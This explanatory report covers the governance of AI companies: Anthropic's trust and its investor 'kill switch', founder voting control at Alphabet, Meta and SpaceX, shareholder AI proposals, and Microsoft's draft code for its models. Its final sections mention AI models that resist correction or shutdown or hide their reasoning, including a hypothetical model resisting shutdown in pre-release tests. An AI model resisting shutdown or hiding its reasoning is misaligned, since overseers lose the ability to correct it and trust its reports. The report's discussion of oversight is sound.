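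Fried and Reiter count the attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 as the second failure. It nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Anthropic has so far avoided a similar crisis, "perhaps" because a supermajority of stockholders could dismiss its guardians. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and predict that few companies will choose guardians without one.

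### How far one precedent goes

Ben & Jerry's is good evidence that guardians can achieve the opposite of what they want, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. Fried and Reiter found only two companies where investors could not dismiss the guardians, and both had a crisis. Even if such boards failed only half the time, there would be a one in four chance of both failing. The paper doesn't claim that guardians always fail, and it acknowledges that those at Ben & Jerry's may have worked well enough for twenty years.

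The sample is small partly because of how the paper defines it. Fried and Reiter exclude the chocolate maker Hershey, controlled by the Hershey Trust, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation. Both companies have outside investors, but their controlling bodies' missions largely agree with those investors' interests. Fried and Reiter also exclude Patagonia and Bosch because they have no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable for studying severe conflict, but they also suggest that choosing a mission carefully may do as much to prevent a crisis as giving investors a kill switch.

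Unilever's losses had other causes as well. In January 2022, during the dispute, investors reacted badly to its failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK for £50 billion. That makes it hard to say how much the ice cream dispute contributed to the fall in Unilever's value or to its chief executive's departure.

The directors' defeat was also due in large part to how the company had divided power. They could announce a decision about the brand, but Unilever controlled the operations and contracts needed to reverse it. A board with full control could have ended the licence, while one with less control might never have made the announcement. Anthropic's structure is better in this respect, because a board that controls the whole company can carry out its own decisions unless employees or suppliers refuse to cooperate.

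The OpenAI case supports the argument only in part. The directors' failure probably weakened the people most worried about safety, but investors, though alarmed, suffered no lasting loss, since OpenAI's valuation rose roughly tenfold by June 2026. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That is a good reason to examine the paper's account closely, though it doesn't discredit the argument.

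### Can a trust restrain people who can end it?

The obvious objection to a kill switch is that trustees will be afraid to cost investors money if investors can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter largely concede this. They write that the switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society" and that it makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little.

How much a kill switch weakens trustees depends on the share of votes needed to use it. Suppose 85% of the votes can end a trust, and its directors delay a model at a cost of 1% of the company's value. Most investors would object, but gathering 85% of the votes is difficult, and investors who agreed with the delay would need only a little more than 15% to protect the trust. If the directors proposed to stop developing advanced AI altogether, almost every investor would have a reason to vote to end the trust. A kill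 switch therefore leaves trustees fairly free in moderate disputes but weak in extreme ones, when humanity would most need them.

Since Anthropic's listing, the founders have been a greater threat to the trust than ordinary investors. The Class F share protects the company from shareholders who want quick profits, so the trust no longer has to do this alone. But if Mowshowitz is right about the override, the trust can't reliably restrain the founders when their employees support them, which leaves the public much less protected from a founder's sincere mistake than from greedy investors. The trust would be most useful in a dispute that divided the staff or in which some founders sided with the trustees.

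Outside companies can also pressure the board through contracts, whatever their voting rights. Google owns non-voting stock, but it can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, Rijo reports. The chip maker Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for computing equipment, at 9% interest, rising to 13% in what the contract calls a breach period. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. If the trust's directors voted to delay a model, Anthropic might not receive money it was counting on to pay those bills.

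Fried and Reiter also point out that even a stronger trust could not stop competitors from taking any business Anthropic gave up. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. A board majority chosen by the trust could overrule that policy, though its members may well agree with it.

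### What the trust has done so far

The trust has used its power mainly to appoint directors. Its first appointee, Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In early 2026 the trust appointed Narasimhan and, as loops infers, Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. All four have run or helped run large companies. None specializes in AI safety, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has two members who do.

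The trustees have similar strengths. Neil "Buddy" Shah, their chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was empty that month, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed for his background in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee.

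Mowshowitz thinks this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He seems to be right, because the trustees' experience equips them well to notice a chief executive who hides a conflict of interest, but they would find it harder to judge the quality of a test for deceptive behaviour in a model. They can, however, hire or consult technical experts, and Stubbs is used to judging scientific evidence.

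The trust was also slow to use its power to appoint most of the board. If Longterm Wiki is right that the phase-in period ended in November 2024, the trust could have had a majority about seventeen months before Narasimhan's appointment gave it one. The trustees may have been waiting for the right person, which would be sensible, but nobody has publicly explained the delay.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, opposing a release or making Anthropic change a decision. Its advice may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has required the board to consult the trust about changes, and the trustees could have improved a draft privately. But trustees who seldom disagree with management would leave the same public record. Outsiders could better tell which is true if the trustees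 reported each year how many advance notices they received, how often they objected and whether the company changed course. When loops wrote in October about the board seat that Kreps left in May, it had been empty for more than four months. The trustees had not filled it, although appointing directors is the one power that is clearly theirs.

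## Founder control and shareholder votes at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold enough votes to choose every director. No trust or charity limits their power, whereas Anthropic's founders share power over the board with a trust. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its directors answer mainly to large investment funds.

### Two founders and ten votes a share

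Alphabet has three classes of stock. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share none. Classes A and C trade publicly, while insiders hold nearly all of Class B. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the holdings on 6 April 2026.

| Holder | Shares that carry votes | Votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 389 million Class B | 3.89 billion | 27.4% |
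| Sergey Brin | 359 million Class B | 3.59 billion | 25.3% |
| Everyone else | 5,824 million Class A, 88 million Class B | 6.70 billion | 47.3% |

Alphabet's founders have 52.7% of the votes but only about 11% of the shares that carry votes. Their total stake is harder to work out because the table of holdings leaves out Class C shares, which carry no votes and make up 45% of all the stock. Brin had about 360 million Class C shares in February, according to Alphabet's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). Those and his Class B shares amount to roughly 6% of the company, and he has about a quarter of the votes.

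The founders' share of the vote grows when other shareholders don't vote. At the annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on most questions, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data company. The founders' 7.5 billion votes would be 60% of that total.

Seven of Alphabet's ten directors count as independent. They could outvote Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and hold back a Gemini model that the founders wanted to release. But shareholders elect the directors every year and can remove them without giving a reason. The founders could replace all seven even if every other shareholder voted to keep them.

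It would rarely come to that, because people likely to defy the founders seldom get onto the board. Two of the seven independent directors, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, have served alongside Page and Brin since the 1990s. But neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so if they voted on opposite sides, the other shareholders would decide the result.

Alphabet's outside shareholders can register objections but can do little else. Board chair John Hennessy was re-elected with 85% of the vote, but one analysis estimates that he would have received only 54% without the Class B shares. Shareholders approved Alphabet's executive pay with 81% of the vote, although only about 41% of the outside vote supported it. The company will not hold another vote on pay until 2029.

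Alphabet argues that its share structure protects it from short-term pressure and lets it make large bets on technology such as AI. The argument has some merit, because founders whom investors can't remove can delay a profitable model even if those investors object. But they can also release a dangerous one, and the structure gives nobody else a way to stop them.

Microsoft's directors can more easily disagree with their chief executive, Satya Nadella. If they delayed a model against his wishes, he could not vote them out. Large investment funds could, but they would have to agree with one another, and they own shares in so many companies that they rarely try.

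### Which committee answers for AI

| Company | Body responsible for AI | What its mandate covers | What is public about its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The full board, with help from the Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks | One committee meeting in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible AI policies and programmes | An internal council's reports reach it through the chief executive |
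| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, as of 2025 | AI development and young users' well-being | No sign that it saw the chatbot rules on minors |
| SpaceX | No committee that stock exchange rules require | Not applicable | No account of how directors handled Grok's sexualised images |

Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, having promised such a committee earlier that year to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations. Its three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, also make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025. The new committee therefore gave the same directors more work, but it did put AI-related risks on a separate agenda.

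The committee's mandate names reputation but not ethics. According to a 2026 shareholder proposal, Alphabet added civil and human rights to its committees' charters, then removed them five years later when it reorganised the committees. Alphabet's reply did not dispute this, but said that the full board oversees the human rights risks of AI and that broad wording keeps the committees "nimble and flexible". Broad wording lets the committee take up any subject, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether a product harms people who have no way to damage Alphabet.

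The committee has full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. It could, for example, send its own evaluators to Google DeepMind to examine how staff tested a new model. Alphabet's proxy statement describes these powers in detail but gives no example of the committee using them to investigate AI.

Microsoft says its committee provides "oversight and guidance on responsible AI policies and programs". Guidance is much weaker than the approval right of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Below the board, Microsoft has an unusually large internal system. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* reports more than 400 people working on responsible AI by early 2025 and over 900 cases submitted for review as sensitive uses. A committee of part-time directors can look at only a few of those cases, so its oversight depends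 heavily on who picks them.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separates model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale from lesser risks, which the company handles through its ordinary AI governance programme. The directors could sensibly start by asking to see every case in the more serious group.

Outsiders know less about Meta, which publishes no regular report on responsible AI. Under the settlement of its privacy lawsuit, a board committee will receive quarterly summaries of privacy issues, but these may not cover what the company's chatbots say to children.

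### How SpaceX oversees xAI

An xAI manager who thinks a model is unsafe works for SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. Musk also chooses the other directors. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing document, his Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and the combined votes of all his shares elect the rest.

SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk even if they all agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. OpenAI's board, by contrast, was able to remove Sam Altman, though he returned within days.

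As a controlled company, SpaceX also needs an independent audit committee but not independent committees for pay or nominations, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). An audit committee member whom Musk can replace at any time has only limited independence, even if they meet the exchange's definition of an independent director.

The merger has probably reduced the attention that xAI gets from directors, because nine people now oversee rockets, satellite internet, a social network and an AI developer. They will hear within minutes if a rocket explodes, but they may never discuss a chatbot that slowly encourages a user's delusions. However, SpaceX is a listed company and has to disclose its main risks, which xAI never had to do as a private one. The quarterly whistleblower reports required by California's SB 53 should also reach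 the directors, whether or not Musk wants to pass them on.

Musk also bears more of the financial cost of a scandal than the other founders do. In April 2026 he owned about 42% of SpaceX's equity, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). A $1 billion fine would therefore cost him about $420 million, while the same fine at Meta would cost Mark Zuckerberg about $130 million. His stake gives Musk a strong reason to avoid fines, but no reason to prevent harm that goes unpunished.

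Investors objected to these arrangements before the listing. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, the officials in charge of New York City's, New York State's and California's big public pension funds, complained especially about a plan to make shareholders arbitrate claims under federal securities law. They knew of no other major American company that had gone public with such a rule. CII also listed the rule among its concerns.

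Arbitration is usually private, which matters to the oversight of AI because much of the public record about OpenAI's and Meta's boards comes from open court cases. If SpaceX misled investors about Grok's safety, an arbitrator might award them money without the public seeing the evidence. Texas law also lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3%, before they can sue on its behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, 3% would be worth $52.5 billion.

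### What Alphabet's shareholders asked for

In June 2026, Alphabet held votes on ten shareholder proposals. The board opposed all of them, and none passed. Six dealt with AI, data or the founders' control.

| Request to Alphabet | Reported support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Add responsible AI and human rights to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
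| Report on data practices that could help governments with surveillance, censorship or targeting | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Commission an outside assessment of how to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on the oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The estimates in the last column come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which assumes that every Class B share was voted with the board. This method gives the highest possible level of outside support, although the analysis describes it as conservative. If some Class B holders stayed away or voted for a proposal, Class A support was lower than the table shows.

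Founder control decided the vote on equal voting rights at Alphabet, but even on these generous figures, every proposal for more oversight of AI would have failed with the founders' votes excluded. Most outside investors agreed with the board or didn't care enough to oppose it.

The United Church of Canada's pension plan, which made the request about the Audit Committee, argued that the October 2025 changes had left nobody formally accountable for AI's effects on human rights. The board answered that all its directors regularly discuss AI strategy and that they have "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". The founders and several other directors do know a lot about technology, but that doesn't make any of them responsible for raising a human rights problem. Support may have been low because the proposal specified how the board should organise itself, which large funds often dislike,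 while the more popular proposals asked only for information.

Vancity Investment Management, which filed the misinformation proposal, cited a finding by the rating company NewsGuard that Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet replied that one of its testing teams had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses in its models. The exercises are evidence of effort, but they don't show whether Gemini's error rate fell, which an outside assessment could have measured.

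The data privacy proposal came closest to addressing military use. It said that Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel's government, might conflict with Google's rules against harmful uses. The board's reply described Google's privacy controls and its published figures on government requests for data, but did not mention Nimbus.

### Votes at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's shareholders considered six outside proposals on 5 December 2025. Boardroom Alpha lists them by subject:

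- the risk of censorship through a European security programme
- oversight of the data used for AI
- data operations in countries with serious human rights problems
- checks on whether customers misuse Microsoft's technology to violate human rights
- AI tools for oil and gas production
- ethics in choosing training data

Microsoft's board opposed all six proposals and shareholders rejected them, GeekWire reported. But the two human rights proposals won more than a quarter of the vote, far more than any of the others, after a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. A year earlier, shareholders had rejected three proposals on AI risks and another on military uses. The board said its existing safeguards covered all four.

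Insiders don't hold a large block of Microsoft's votes, so its published result is close to what outside investors think. Outside support for the human rights proposals at Microsoft was only somewhat higher than the 18.5% estimated for Alphabet's data privacy proposal. Yet Alphabet reported 6% support, which makes the proposal's backing among outside investors look much smaller than it probably was.

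Shareholders at Meta's May 2026 meeting asked for measures including a report on AI data risks, human rights checks and a link between executives' pay and child safety, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). The board opposed every shareholder proposal, and Barchart (2026) reported that they all failed.

The shareholder proposals at Meta could hardly have passed without Mark Zuckerberg's support. Meta (2026) disclosed that holders of 1.758 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in the vote. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they had 66% of the votes present, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. If Class B holders opposed a proposal, it would have received only 34% even with every Class A vote in favor. On the same assumption, a proposal that Meta reported at 17% had the support of about half of the Class A votes.

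Some shareholders want Meta to publish vote results separately for each share class. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* estimates that earlier proposals to do this, and to phase out the extra votes, won a majority among independent shareholders. Publishing the figures would cost almost nothing and take no power from Zuckerberg, but it would make it harder for the directors to treat a proposal's defeat as evidence that investors are satisfied.

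### What a losing vote can do

Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, because corporate law leaves decisions such as delaying a model or cancelling a contract to the directors. Federal rules let a company leave binding proposals on such matters off the ballot, so shareholders word their proposals as requests. A board may refuse a request even if 90% of votes support it.

A large minority can still put pressure on directors, especially at a company like Microsoft, where a quarter of the vote represents hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares. If the board ignores those investors, they can vote against the members of the responsible committee the following year. Companies therefore sometimes offer to publish part of what shareholders want if the shareholders withdraw their proposal.

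Shareholder votes are a slow way to change a company's conduct. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after press reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians. Its shareholders voted more than two months later, so journalists and protesting employees probably had more influence than the vote.

A company may also exclude a proposal from later ballots if it won less than 5% of the vote the first time, and the threshold rises if the proposal fails again. The request for AI oversight at Alphabet got 3.7%, so the company can exclude similar proposals for the next three years. Among outside shareholders, support may have been more than twice the 5% threshold. The founders' extra votes can therefore keep a proposal off later ballots as well as defeat it the first time.

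### Microsoft's draft code for its models

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a set of rules for how its own AI models should behave. The 37-page document is meant to guide the models it develops from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning.

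Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, presented the draft code. He described five or six months of work, consultations with experts and six weeks of public comment, after which Microsoft would train its models on the code, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The steps he described didn't include a vote by the directors, and the law doesn't require one.

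The board still has good reason to take part. The draft says Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's equivalent document says the company is "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude could have moral status. Microsoft may be right, but philosophers and scientists disagree about the question, and a mistake could be serious if companies run billions of copies of such systems. Directors should discuss an ethical question this large before their company commits to an answer. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee already oversees responsible AI policies, so it is the obvious place to start that discussion.

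Enforcing the code depends on how engineers train and test each model, but directors can decide in advance what happens when a model breaks it. Suppose a new model resists shutdown in 4 of 10,000 tests a week before its release. Under a literal reading of "never", Microsoft should hold it back, but the managers responsible for the launch will be tempted to call the result a testing error. If the committee had already required a report of every such failure and its own approval for any release that followed one, the managers could not decide alone. The committee could also require its approval for any later change that weakens the code.

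The directors could also examine the code's scope, which covers Microsoft's in-house models but not the models from OpenAI and other developers that some of its products run on. A customer who reads that Microsoft's AI never resists shutdown may not realise that the promise doesn't apply to those outside models. Shareholders can ask about this at the next annual meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page lists for 8 December 2026.
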